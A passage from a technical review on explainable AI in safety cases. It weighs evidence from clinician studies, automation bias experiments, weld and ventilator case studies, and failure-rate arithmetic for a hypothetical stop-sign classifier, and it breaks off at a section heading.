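Ud Din and colleagues find the results for example-based explanations more consistently positive, but their category includes counterfactuals, which are altered images. The largest study in that category tested counterfactuals on 118 non-experts. The evidence on similar cases is much more limited. In one study, showing similar cases to 16 clinicians raised their accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. In another, ten clinicians made better judgements when they saw evidence both for and against a diagnosis, which is consistent with the result for contrasting birds.

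*Deep Prototype Learning*, a survey from November 2026, found only one study that tested prototype networks on clinicians, by Nicolson and colleagues. Ten clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images, first alone, then with the network's prediction, and finally with its prototypes. The prototypes made them more confident but did not significantly change their reliance on the network, and some clinicians did worse with the prototypes than without them.

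Clinicians may not want an explanation of either kind. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) followed the development of a system that looks for signs of cerebral palsy in infants' movements. The developers had expected to need methods such as LIME or Grad-CAM, but the clinicians preferred a graph of the system's predictions for each five-second interval. In one case they disagreed with the system but decided to watch the child more closely, a response that an experiment with only "accept" and "reject" would not have recorded.

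### Automation bias and experience

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build up the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The radiologists' accuracy was:

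| Experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the harm from wrong suggestions, but even the most experienced group got more than half of those cases wrong. Wrong advice can also make radiologists miss disease they would otherwise find. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, radiologists working alone missed 2.7% of abnormalities on chest X-rays. When the AI wrongly reported no abnormality, they missed 20.7% to 33.0%, depending on how the result was presented.

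A heatmap doesn't seem to keep people from following incorrect suggestions. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, radiologists often looked at the heatmap before the suggestion. They still made a correct diagnosis 78% of the time when the suggestion was correct and an incorrect one 72% of the time when it was incorrect. Error did not differ significantly between the experimental groups.

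Experts can also rely on a classifier too little. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* found that examiners disregarded correct advice and made a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. Non-experts were more likely than experts to correct a mistake after correct advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, however, early-career and established dermatologists did not differ significantly in how much they gained from the AI. Correct advice raised accuracy by 3% and incorrect advice lowered it by 7%.

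Lay people's judgement depends mainly on whether they know the subject. Nguyen and colleagues (2022) also calculated the accuracy of a system that accepts the classifier's most confident decisions automatically and leaves the rest to people. Averaged over four classifiers, this arrangement raised accuracy by 2.11 percentage points on everyday photographs but by only 0.02 points on birds. People who can't tell two species apart can add little to the classifier's decision, with or without an explanation.

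### From the laboratory to the road

In most of these experiments, people judged one still image at a time and knew that some of the labels would be wrong. The experimenters also made errors common to measure how people responded to them. An operator whose classifier fails once in 10,000 decisions might go for weeks without seeing an error, and would probably be less alert when one occurred. The radiologists in the mammography experiment saw only ten correct suggestions before the first errors.

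Time pressure could make over-reliance worse. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* reports wide concern about this, but none of the experiments above gave some people less time than others, and none involved drivers or drone pilots at work. A driver approaching a junction could perhaps glance at a heatmap, but would hardly have time to compare five photographs of signs.

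Studies that use fixed images also leave out the operator's influence on the images the classifier receives. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes a live experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with ultrasound. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on who held the probe, and its help did not improve the operators' biopsy decisions. Five patients are too few for a general conclusion about accuracy. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review from October 2026, notes that no experimenter has yet deliberately given sonographers wrong advice while they scan.

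Ud Din and colleagues found no study that followed clinicians over the long term to see whether they learn when to trust a system, stop looking at its explanations, or lose some of their own skill.

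## Which safety-case claims each kind can support

An explanation that is of little use to an operator may still help an engineer or an accident investigator, because they need to answer different questions. In a safety case those questions become claims, and the value of a heatmap or a set of training images depends on the claim it has to support.

### Five claims about a sign classifier

Suppose a company wants to run cars in one city with the stop-sign classifier. A safety driver sits behind the wheel, and when the car has stopped because a sign is unclear, a remote reviewer can check the label. The main claim is still that the classifier misses at most one stop sign in 10,000. Test results have to support that figure, but explanations could support five other claims:

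| Claim | Who reads the explanation | When |
|---|---|---|
| The training data cover the operating conditions | developers and assessors | before deployment |
| The classifier uses features relevant to the task | developers and assessors | before deployment |
| A given decision is justified | the remote reviewer | while the car waits |
| An operator can intervene in time | the safety driver | in the seconds before the car must brake |
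| An incident can be investigated | investigators | after a failure |

A heatmap is evidence about the classifier only if it is faithful. A safety case that uses an explanation as evidence must therefore also include claims about the explanation.

Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, organise these further claims into a pattern, a reusable argument with blanks for the details of a particular system. The pattern comes from the University of York. Its main claim is that the model is interpretable enough in a stated context, and three claims support it:

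- The method explains the right thing, and does so faithfully enough.
- The right people get the explanation at the right time and in the right setting.
- They can understand the format.

Ward and Habli's example is a system from the AI company DeepMind that checks scans of the retina for eye disease. One network turns the scan into a map of tissue types, and a second network uses the map to suggest a diagnosis. Clinicians work in the same two steps, so they can check the map before they consider the diagnosis. Ward and Habli call this explanation faithful by definition, because the map is part of the system. That is true of the structure, since the second network receives only the map. But the second network could still rely on the wrong part of the map, and neither network is itself explained.

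### The training data cover the operating conditions

Nobody can write down what every picture of a stop sign looks like, so the training data in effect become the specification, as *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) points out. The consultancy Adelard wrote the report for the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear regulator.

Exemplars are the most useful explanations for this claim, because only they show the training data. The company could photograph 2,000 signs around the city and retrieve the three nearest training images for each. If the nearest images for signs photographed at dusk were all taken in daylight, the training set probably has few pictures taken at dusk.

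Short distances are harder to interpret than long ones, because they can mean either that the training data cover a condition or that the network is insensitive to it. If the embedding barely changes with the light level, a photograph taken at dusk will lie very close to a daylight one even when the training set contains no dusk images. To tell which is the case, the company needs to count the training images for each condition without relying on the network, for example by using the time of day recorded with each photograph.

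A heatmap can at most suggest a gap in the training data. A sufficient explanation gives slightly stronger evidence if it states its condition as a range, because developers can then count the training images that meet the condition. A low count means that few examples support the decision.

The company also needs to know how common each condition is on the city's roads. Adelard notes that training favours the inputs that occur most often, so a claim about performance depends on the mix of inputs as well as their limits. The mix can drift after deployment, for instance as sensors degrade. Developers can add a monitor for unfamiliar inputs, but Adelard advises against relying heavily on one.

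### The classifier uses relevant features

Published safety arguments use explanations mainly for this second claim. The fullest example uses hospital measurements rather than images. In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022) trained a network to predict, from 25 patient features, whether a patient on a mechanical ventilator will be ready to come off it within the next hour. A patient taken off too early may urgently need the breathing tube again, and one taken off too late risks complications such as pneumonia.

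Their safety argument follows the stages of development and uses three kinds of explanation.

Feature importance supports the claim that the network relies on clinically valid factors. Jia and colleagues scored each feature with DeepLIFT, which, like integrated gradients, compares an input with a reference input. They then averaged the scores over the whole data set. The highest-ranked features were the patient's level of sedation or agitation, the oxygen fraction, the ventilator mode and two airway pressures. Ethnicity, gender and age scored near zero. Clinicians and the medical literature, including a published checklist for weaning, supported this ranking.

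Influential training cases can support a choice about which data to train on. Some patients in the records had come off the ventilator but needed the tube again within 48 hours. Jia and colleagues trained one network with these patients and one without, then picked a test patient on whom the two disagreed. The network trained with them wrongly predicted that the test patient was ready to come off the ventilator. Influence functions ranked three of the patients who had needed the tube again among the 15 training cases that had harmed the prediction most, so Jia and colleagues left the whole group out. Their diagnosis is plausible, but it is based on a single test patient. Comparing the two networks on every patient on whom they disagreed would have been stronger evidence.

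Counterfactuals support the claim of robustness. For one 78-year-old patient, a program searched for small changes that would flip the prediction from "continue" to "ready". Each of the three examples it found changed at least five features, which Jia and colleagues count as robustness for this patient. They acknowledge that one patient is not enough. The search also does not prove that no smaller change would flip the prediction. Proving that would take a verifier of the kind used for sufficient explanations.

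Jia and colleagues do not think this evidence is enough to justify using the network on patients, and they leave parts of the argument open, including the claim about data quality. The argument is also hard to apply to images. An average over patients makes sense because "oxygen fraction" means the same thing for every patient, but pixel 5,000 may be sky in one photograph and part of a sign in the next. A developer of the sign classifier would first have to group the pixels into named parts such as sign, pole and road, and the program that did this would make its own errors. For images, Jia and colleagues instead suggest concept scores such as TCAV, with experts naming the concepts in advance.

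They also prefer feature importance to rules for this claim, because clinicians agree more easily on which factors matter than on exact rules. This counts against using sufficient explanations to support the claim, since they are a kind of rule. But a single sufficient explanation can refute the claim. If the classifier still returns "stop" when everything in a photograph except the white line is covered, it does not need the sign to return "stop". Finding the octagon sufficient in a thousand photographs would not prove that the classifier needs the sign, because one image can have several sufficient regions.

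Similar examples are the weakest evidence here, though developers can make them more informative by erasing the white line from a photograph and checking whether the examples retrieved for it change.

### When a heatmap agrees with a defect

*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) makes this kind of argument for an image classifier. Three of the paper's five authors work at the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable", the British principle that a company must reduce a risk until reducing it further would cost disproportionately more than it is worth. The classifier, a neural network, sorts X-ray images of welds into four classes: no anomaly, cracking, porosity (gas pockets) and lack of penetration, where weld metal is missing from the joint.

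Di Francesco and colleagues show a plain gradient map and a Grad-CAM map for one image that the network correctly classified as lack of penetration. Both maps highlight the dark horizontal line where the metal is missing. The researchers treat this agreement as evidence that the network classifies images in a valid way.

How much it supports that conclusion depends on how often the map would mark the line if the network relied on something else. In terms of odds:

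odds after seeing the map = odds before × P(map marks the line | network uses the line) / P(map marks the line | network uses something else)

Suppose the odds that the network uses the line are even beforehand, and the probability of seeing the evidence is 0.9 if it does and 0.6 if it doesn't. Seeing the evidence raises the odds to 1.5, so confidence that the network uses the line rises from 50% to 60%. If the second probability were 0.1, confidence would rise to 90%.

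These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for this network. The second probability may be high, because the line is probably the most conspicuous thing in the picture, and heatmaps in the planted-shortcut experiments marked a hospital tag almost as strongly when the network ignored it as when the network used it. However, the plain gradient and Grad-CAM both passed the weight-randomisation test on other networks, so their maps do not depend on the image alone. The agreement is therefore weak evidence. The gradient map also uses absolute values, so it cannot show whether the dark line counted for or against the label.

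The choice of image weakens the argument further. These are the test results for the 169 defective welds:

| Defect | Test images | Passed as "no anomaly" |
|---|---|---|
| Cracking | 64 | 2 |
| Porosity | 45 | 7 |
| Lack of penetration | 60 | 0 |

The heatmap comes from the only type of defect the network never missed. The dangerous errors were in the other two classes, above all porosity, where the network passed about one defective weld in six as sound. Di Francesco and colleagues warn that "cherry picked" instances are not informative enough to evaluate risk. They estimate risk from the test counts, without using the heatmap. By those estimates, a human inspector, assumed to be perfect, was the better choice for every type of defect, and the automated options were cheaper only for sound welds.

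They also altered the image step by step until the network changed its label to "no anomaly", and pointed out changes that lined up with the missing metal. This is a better test because it measures the network's response. But the procedure could alter any pixel, and small changes almost anywhere can sometimes flip a network's label. A stricter test would be to fill in only the dark line, on many images, and count how often the label changes. Another would be to draw such a line on images of sound welds. The test should also include the nine defective welds that the network passed.

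### A given decision is justified

The company writes the safety case before the car meets any particular sign, so the case cannot contain evidence about the car's decision on that sign. It can claim that decisions passing a certain check are right at least a certain share of the time. The check can include an explanation, and the company can then measure how often the decisions that pass are right.

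Of the three kinds of explanation, exemplars fit this approach most easily. In the drone experiment, split votes were wrong much more often than unanimous ones, so a car could pass images with split votes to the remote reviewer, provided that the vote catches errors that low confidence alone would miss. Examples from several likely classes would help the reviewer more than examples from the predicted class alone. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) similarly conclude in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* that a doctor needs to know why a system chose one diagnosis over the other possible ones.

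A heatmap could also trigger a check, for example when most of the heat lies outside the sign. But in the chest X-ray study, a similar measure added almost nothing beyond the network's confidence for flagged findings.

A sufficient explanation supports a more explicit argument, for example that the photograph meets condition φ, that the classifier labels every photograph meeting φ "stop", and that 99% of those photographs really show stop signs. The proof establishes the second claim, but the third has to be tested on labelled images. If φ fixed hundreds of values, too few photographs would meet it to estimate the percentage.

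### An operator can intervene in time

The safety driver has too little time to use explanations that consist of exemplars or lists of conditions. Suppose the car travels at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, and the sign becomes legible 60 metres before the junction. Braking at 5 metres per second squared takes about 19 metres, and the car covers another 21 during a reaction time of 1.5 seconds. That leaves 20 metres, or 1.4 seconds, for the driver to realise that the classifier is wrong.

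Delseny and colleagues, a working group whose members came mostly from French aerospace, rail and car companies, argue that an operator taking over control from a system must be aware of the situation and understand why the handover is happening, what problem the system has not solved, and which actions are available. They argue that the operator doesn't need to know the model's internal logic, and that knowing it may even do harm when the operator has to react quickly. For a driver who supervises continuously, the group wants the display to show at once what the system has decided and which object in the scene led to the decision.

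A box around the sign with the label "give way" would do that. It is a very simple explanation by reason, and a driver can compare it with the road at a glance. A heatmap over the windscreen would carry more information but take longer to read. Neither helps if the classifier overlooks the sign, because there is no decision to explain. The driver then has to notice that a box is missing.

Adelard's steps for handling an error include detecting that something is wrong, explaining the cause, and controlling the incident to prevent further harm. A driver has to detect the error and control the car, but can leave others to explain the cause. Adelard recommends research into how operators can detect AI errors by means "beyond explainability". It also warns that some errors, such as a wrong but highly plausible output, have no visible symptoms.

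Before a drive, instructors can use exemplars to show drivers the kinds of sign that the classifier has confused. But only a timed trial, with realistic speeds and rare classifier errors, can show that drivers intervene soon enough.

### An incident can be investigated

Investigators need less from an explanation, because it only has to suggest a cause, which they have time to test. McDermid and colleagues list accident investigators, courts and insurers among the people who may want explanations of AI systems. Delseny and colleagues add that an explanation used after a failure should help identify the root cause and show how far the problem extends.

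Suppose a car drives through a junction because the classifier labelled a stop sign "speed limit". Each kind of explanation gives the investigators something to do:

- A heatmap for "speed limit" might mark a round sticker on the sign. They can remove the sticker from the photograph and run the classifier again.
- A sufficient explanation might show that the sticker alone produces the label. They can then search the fleet's stored photographs for other signs that meet the same condition.
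- The nearest training images might include stop signs wrongly labelled as speed limits. The investigators can correct the labels, retrain the network and see whether the error goes away. They can also search the stored photographs for images close to the one that failed.

The second and third searches help show how far the problem extends, which a single heatmap cannot do. The third case requires retraining because a similar training image is not always influential.

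All this requires the company to keep the original image, the exact version of the network and the settings of the explanation method, since a different layer or baseline can produce a different map. The company must also test the repair thoroughly because, as Adelard points out, changing the data or the model can alter behaviour on inputs unrelated to the original error.

The company can test this claim before deployment by planting a fault in a copy of the network, giving a team the logs of one failure, and checking whether the team finds the cause.

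### Can explanations be validated like other evidence?

The most serious doubt about all five uses is that there is no accepted way to show that an explanation is correct. Delseny and colleagues wrote in 2021 that concrete methods for showing this were still lacking. A year later, Jia and colleagues noted that different methods did best in different evaluations. For example, the plain gradient passed the weight-randomisation test but did not stand out in another comparison, where Grad-CAM was among the most reliable methods. Tests published since then have not settled the matter.

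Another concern is that people present approximations as facts. *Every Explanation Is a Simplification*, an article in a newsletter on AI assurance, describes an explanation as a compressed version of the model's behaviour that necessarily leaves something out. LIME's usual chart, for instance, does not show how far its simple model differs from the network. The article cites a 2022 study in which 28% to 48% of the features with the highest raw attention weights influenced the output in the direction opposite to what a viewer would assume.

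Jia and colleagues cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's broader objection that explanations added to an opaque model "must be wrong", because a completely faithful explanation would make the original model unnecessary. Her argument applies to explanations that try to reproduce the whole model, but not to a class activation map, which only breaks the score down by location.

Developers may also choose explanations because they look good. Suppose an object fills 30% of a picture, so a heatmap with no information about the network has a 30% chance of peaking on it. A developer who tries five independent methods that produce such heatmaps has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of getting at least one convincing map. Anyone who sees only that map will overestimate its value. Ward and Habli mention the related problem that quite different explanations can all score highly on fidelity.

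The reply to these doubts is that a safety engineer can treat an explanation method like any other source of evidence. *Every Explanation Is a Simplification* asks what the method trades away, under what conditions it is reliable, what would break those conditions, and what shows that they hold now. Documenting the answers, it argues, "is what turns an output into evidence". For the sign classifier, this could mean the following:

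1. Fix the method, its settings and the sample of images before looking at any results, and report all the maps.
2. Run the weight-randomisation test on this network.
3. Train copies of the network with known shortcuts, and count how often the method reveals them and how often it raises a false alarm on a clean copy.
4. Repeat the work whenever the network changes.

The third step would supply the two probabilities missing from the weld argument. It would also replace the claim that the map is correct, which nobody can check directly, with a claim about how well the method detects faults of a certain kind. This seems right to me in principle, though a method that finds planted white lines may still miss a shortcut that nobody thought to plant.

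Published cases have so far done only part of this. The ventilator argument includes a separate claim that the choice of explanation method is reasonable, but supports it with written reasons, such as DeepLIFT's ability to cope with saturation, and not with a measured error rate. Di Francesco and colleagues do not report an error rate for their heatmaps either.

### What regulators ask for

In nuclear power, ONR (2024) published a policy paper on how its approach fits the British government's five principles for AI. One of these, "appropriate transparency and explainability", does not prescribe a technique. ONR (2026) has since completed a seven-month project with industry on computer vision and data classification, to explore how regulation can support the safe use of AI.

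The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* describes a project in which regulators, companies and technologists discussed a system that looks for anomalies in a plant's operating data. Participants considered explainable AI essential for supporting a safety justification but insufficient by itself where the safety stakes are high. They wanted quantitative justifications that an auditor can check, together with independent layers of protection. A heatmap alone would hardly meet that standard, but a measured detection rate for the heatmap method might contribute.

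The European Union's AI Act applies across sectors. *Every Explanation Is a Simplification* quotes its Article 13, which requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that deploy them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Either kind of explanation could in principle help those organisations do this.

Jia and colleagues derived three objectives for medical devices from a 2019 discussion paper by the US Food and Drug Administration and 2017 guidance from an international forum of device regulators: good performance, correctly built software and clinical validation. They saw a role for explanations only in clinical validation, where feature importance could be used to check the clinical factors and counterfactuals to check robustness. This division was their proposal, and neither document requires it.

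Delseny and colleagues expected certification authorities for aviation, rail and road vehicles to want explanations both to gain confidence in the design and to help the people who operate the system. They were writing for industry and did not set requirements. They recommended neither salient features nor similar examples, and thought the choice should depend on how much the operator has to do and how quickly.

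More recent work focuses more on the system around the model. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes a whole-system argument, and Adelard advises nuclear companies to analyse the complete system, including its operators, before concentrating on the AI component. For the sign classifier, such an analysis would include the brakes, the safety driver and any map of known stop signs, and an explanation of the classifier could support only part of it.

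## Whether explanations can help justify a low failure rate

The safety case for the sign classifier depends on it missing at most one stop sign in 10,000. An explanation can show what the classifier responds to, but not how often it fails. It could still help justify the claimed rate by catching wrong decisions as they happen, or by giving engineers enough confidence in the classifier to test it less.

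### What the integrity levels cover

IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SIL). Each level limits dangerous failures, in which a safety function does not work when needed. The limit is per demand for low-demand functions, such as an emergency shutdown, which act at most once a year, and per hour for functions that act more often or continuously.

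| Level | Low demand: dangerous failures per demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A car approaches stop signs every day, so the hourly SIL limits apply to the sign classifier, not the low-demand ones. Under the low-demand limits, its target of one miss in 10,000 would fall on the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4. At ten signs an hour, that target allows 10⁻³ misses an hour, 100 times the upper limit for SIL 1. To reach even SIL 1 without help from the driver or another system, the classifier would have to miss fewer than one sign in a million. The limits also cover the whole function, including the camera and the brakes, so the classifier's misses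 can account for only part of the allowed failure rate.

In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) explain that engineers currently use failure rates only for random faults, such as a component wearing out. Software fails systematically, because the same input in the same state always gives the same output. Kläs and colleagues nevertheless think a probability makes sense for a learned component, because some faults will almost certainly remain in it and engineers can estimate how often inputs on the road will trigger them.

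### What testing alone costs

If the true miss rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, the company needs enough trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

For a limit of one in 10,000, this gives 29,956 approaches to stop signs without a miss, or about 30,000. A test plan that allows one miss needs about 47,400. The classifier also has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If it misses one sign in 20,000, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 approaches without a miss.

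A car company could run 30,000 trials, and perhaps the three million needed for one miss in a million. But testing alone is impractical in aviation. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) calculate in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that showing a rate of 10⁻⁹ failures an hour this way would take about 115,000 years. As a rule of thumb, if all we know about a system is that it has run for n hours without failure, it has roughly even odds of running for another n. If 1,000 cars each approach 50 stop signs a day, the fleet will repeat the 30,000-trial test in less than a day.

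The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and representative, and that every label is right. Twenty consecutive frames of one sign are closer to one trial than to 20. Even rare label errors can matter. In an example from Kläs and colleagues, a stop-sign classifier is allowed to miss at most 0.2% of signs. To show this with 99.99% confidence in a test on 100,000 images of stop signs, it must miss fewer than 149. If 0.1% of the labels may be wrong, and each wrong label might hide a miss, it must miss fewer than 64. If the limit were one miss in 10,000, the possible label errors alone would be ten times the limit.

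### Explanations as a check on each decision

Suppose the car runs a check on every decision and slows down or calls the remote reviewer when the check raises an alarm. If the classifier misses a share p of the signs and the check catches a share d of those misses, the remaining failure rate is

p × (1 − d)

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, calls d the diagnostic coverage. To bring the failure rate down to one in 10,000, the check needs this coverage:

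| Misses without the check | Share the check must catch |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 50% |

No explanation in the experiments described so far comes close to 99.9%. Split votes caught 51% of the drone classifier's errors, which would reduce an error rate of one in 10 to about one in 20. The heatmap score was mostly close to chance at identifying wrong flags on chest X-rays.

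A check can always catch more errors by raising more alarms, but then it also rejects more correct decisions. As a rough guide, suppose the warning scores of right and wrong decisions follow two bell curves of equal width. The AUROC then determines the cost of catching 99.9% of the errors:

| AUROC of the warning score | Right decisions rejected |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 95% |
| 0.95 | 78% |
| 0.99 | 42% |
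| 0.999 | 10% |

The classifier's own confidence scored about 0.85 on ImageNet networks under changed conditions. A car with a check of that quality would stop for help at almost every sign.

Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, tested a monitor that partly relies on explanations, using a text classifier that predicts which Telegram messages people will forward most. The monitor combines the classifier's uncertainty with two measures of change, one for the inputs and one for the features the classifier relies on. When the classifier answered only the half of the messages that the monitor rated safest, its error rate fell from 29% to 19%. By these figures, the monitor caught about 67% of the errors but also rejected about 43% of the correct answers. Rejecting half the messages at random would have caught 50% of the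 errors.

A developer also has to prove the value of d. In the example from Kläs and colleagues, a check caught 85 of about 200 misses, or 42.5%, but at 99.99% confidence this supports only a claim that d is at least 30%. To show with 95% confidence that d is at least 99.9%, the check would have to catch every one of 2,995 misses. A classifier that misses one sign in ten needs about 30,000 trials to produce that many misses, the same number needed to test the classifier and the check together as one system. Developers could collect misses faster by choosing difficult images, but the check might catch a different share of those.

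Using distance to the nearest training images to warn of unfamiliar conditions raises another difficulty. Kläs and colleagues recommend such warnings but doubt that a safety case can quantify their effect, because nobody has a representative sample of everything outside the intended conditions. By contrast, they say, an engineer can estimate the effect of using satellite navigation to check that the car is still in the country it was tested for.

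### When the check shares the network's errors

It is tempting to multiply failure rates. If the classifier misses one sign in 100 and a check overlooks one problem in 100, the pair should fail once in 10,000. This works only if the check is no worse on the signs that the classifier misses than on other signs. The correct formula is

P(failure) = P(classifier misses) × P(check stays silent, given that the classifier misses)

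A check that uses the same embedding as the classifier is likely to fail on the same signs, because it cannot distinguish two images with the same embedding. Suppose 1% of the missed stop signs share their embedding with some real give-way signs. Even if the check catches all the other misses, its detection rate d is at most 99%, so a classifier that misses one sign in ten still fails on at least one in 1,000.

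A separate network or sensor helps, but it does not justify multiplying the failure rates either. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that systems with diverse components are generally more reliable, but argue that there is no feasible way to show that failures are independent, because some situations are hard for every component. If a classifier misses one stop sign in 100 and a digital map lacks one in 1,000, both would fail on one sign in 100,000 if their failures were independent. But if one stop sign in 5,000 is a temporary sign at roadworks, unlike those in the training data and too new for the map, both will miss it, and these failures alone will be twice the permitted rate.

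Combining the outputs can also cause failures. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian walking a bicycle in Arizona in 2018. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with a laser. Its sensors detected her, but in the last 5.6 seconds before the crash the system repeatedly changed its classification of her among vehicle, unspecified object and bicycle, so it never worked out her path.

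### Explanations as grounds for prior confidence

The figure of 30,000 trials applies if the company knows nothing about the classifier before the test. If it already had good reason to expect a very low miss rate, fewer trials could be enough. Engineers can calculate how many using *conservative Bayesian inference*, which combines the confidence they can justify in advance with the most pessimistic assumption about everything else.

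Suppose engineers are justified in believing, with probability θ, that the classifier never misses a stop sign. The most pessimistic assumption about the remaining probability, 1 − θ, is that the miss rate is just above the limit p, where a test is least likely to reveal the problem. After n trials without a miss, the confidence that the classifier meets the limit is at least

θ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ)

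In conventional safety engineering, prior confidence comes from requirements, design reviews and proofs about the program. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, engineers are 95% confident that a system has no faults. After n hours without failure, they can expect about another 10n hours without one. Without that prior confidence, they would have only even odds of another n. A company can then justify the system's use in stages. Testing supports the first year of use, and a first year without failures helps to justify the second.

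Nobody can seriously claim that an image classifier has no faults. A more modest prior claim is that its miss rate is no higher than some figure below the limit. The pessimistic assumption then puts the rate exactly at that figure if the claim is true. These are the trials needed, all without a miss, to reach 95% confidence in the limit of one in 10,000:

| Prior confidence | In no misses at all | In at most 1 miss in 100,000 | In at most 1 miss in 20,000 |
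|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 29,400 | 32,700 | 58,900 |
| 80% | 15,600 | 17,300 | 31,200 |
| 90% | 7,500 | 8,300 | 14,900 |

Weak prior confidence does not reduce the number of trials needed, and some entries are higher than the original 30,000 because the method is so conservative. The number falls substantially only if engineers are already 80% or 90% sure that the classifier is far better than it needs to be. If they are 90% sure only that it meets the limit, the guaranteed confidence stays at 90% however many trials the classifier passes.

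Suppose a well-validated heatmap method shows that the network relies on the stop sign in every photograph tested. This supports the claim that the network uses relevant features, but a network can rely on the octagon and still miss one sign in ten when the signs are dirty or the light is poor. To use the heatmaps as evidence of a very low miss rate, the company would need evidence that classifiers with such heatmaps usually have one.

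A track record could show whether classifiers that pass a certain explanation test have low failure rates. If a developer examined 29 classifiers that pass the test and found that all of them miss no more than one sign in 100,000, it could be 95% confident that at least 90% of the classifiers that pass are that reliable. Each of the 29 would need about 300,000 trials without a miss, or nearly nine million in total. The record would then save about 21,700 trials on each later classifier, so it would take roughly 400 later classifiers to save as many trials as the record required. Fleets already on the road might supply the trials more cheaply, but nobody seems to have compiled such a record for any explanation method.

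Specialists in both safety and machine learning doubt that developers can obtain the prior confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby note that developers have limited control over what a network learns and little ability to inspect it. Burton notes that heatmaps and similar methods may not measure properties that lead to errors. They can still add confidence to other analyses, for instance by suggesting why the network failed on particular images.

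Explanations are better at lowering prior confidence in a classifier than at raising it. If an explanation exposes the white-line shortcut, the company can stop before it spends anything on 30,000 trials. The discovery also matters for a classifier that has already passed the trials, because its miss rate depends on the city continuing to paint the lines.

### Guarding the classifier instead of trusting it

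Bloomfield and Rushby draw a more radical conclusion from the lack of prior confidence. In what they call the *dependability perspective*, engineers trust learned components as little as possible and base the safety case on parts they understand almost completely. In the *trustworthiness perspective*, engineers try to assure the learned component itself through careful training, analysis and testing. Bloomfield and Rushby see a continuum between the two and value both, but don't consider strong assurance of learned components feasible in most current applications.

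Their main tool is the *guard*, a component that checks the system's behaviour while it runs and intervenes if necessary. A drone that has to stay within a certain airspace is easy to guard, because ordinary satellite navigation can detect when it leaves. A car is harder to guard. A guard that makes the car stop at stop signs has to locate the signs, and if it relies on the classifier for this, it will miss the same signs the classifier misses.

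Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend several layers, as in a nuclear power station, where a control system runs the plant, a limitation system intervenes if the plant leaves its normal range, and an assured shutdown system guarantees safety. In a car, one learned system would drive and a second, different learned system would watch for hazards. The safety claim would rest on a conventional backup such as emergency braking. The backup can be crude, but frequent hard braking would be unacceptable, so the learned layers must keep its interventions rare. They also suggest *micro-ODDs*, narrow sets of driving conditions such as slow traffic or an open motorway, each with a backup designed for it.

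In such a design, a weak explanation-based check can still be useful. If the votes of neighbouring images catch half of the classifier's errors, the backup may have to intervene only about half as often. The safety claim does not depend on the check, so nobody has to show that it reaches 99.9%. The hard part is building a backup that covers the hazard. Emergency braking does not recognise stop signs, so the company would need something like a map of known signs that makes the car slow down at each one.

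Bloomfield and Rushby list explanations among the ways to reduce trust in learned perception, alongside diversity, layered defences and micro-ODDs. But they develop only the other three for perception, and their detailed discussion of explanations concerns systems that make decisions under a stated policy. For example, a bank's system might refuse a loan and add that it would have approved it if the applicant had earned $5,000 more. A conventional program can check this explanation against the bank's lending rules and block the decision if they conflict. How the system produced the decision and the explanation doesn't matter as long as both pass an independent check, although developers should be careful because people can manipulate such explanations.

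The classifier's output "stop sign" can't be checked against a set of rules, because whether it is right depends on what is at the junction, and the car needs perception to find that out. An explanation could still identify a region for an independent sensor to check. If a heatmap marks a region as the sign, lidar could check whether there is a flat plate there at a plausible height. This would catch some false detections, but it would not help with a missed sign, for which there may be no region to check.

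### Assurance for the learned component itself

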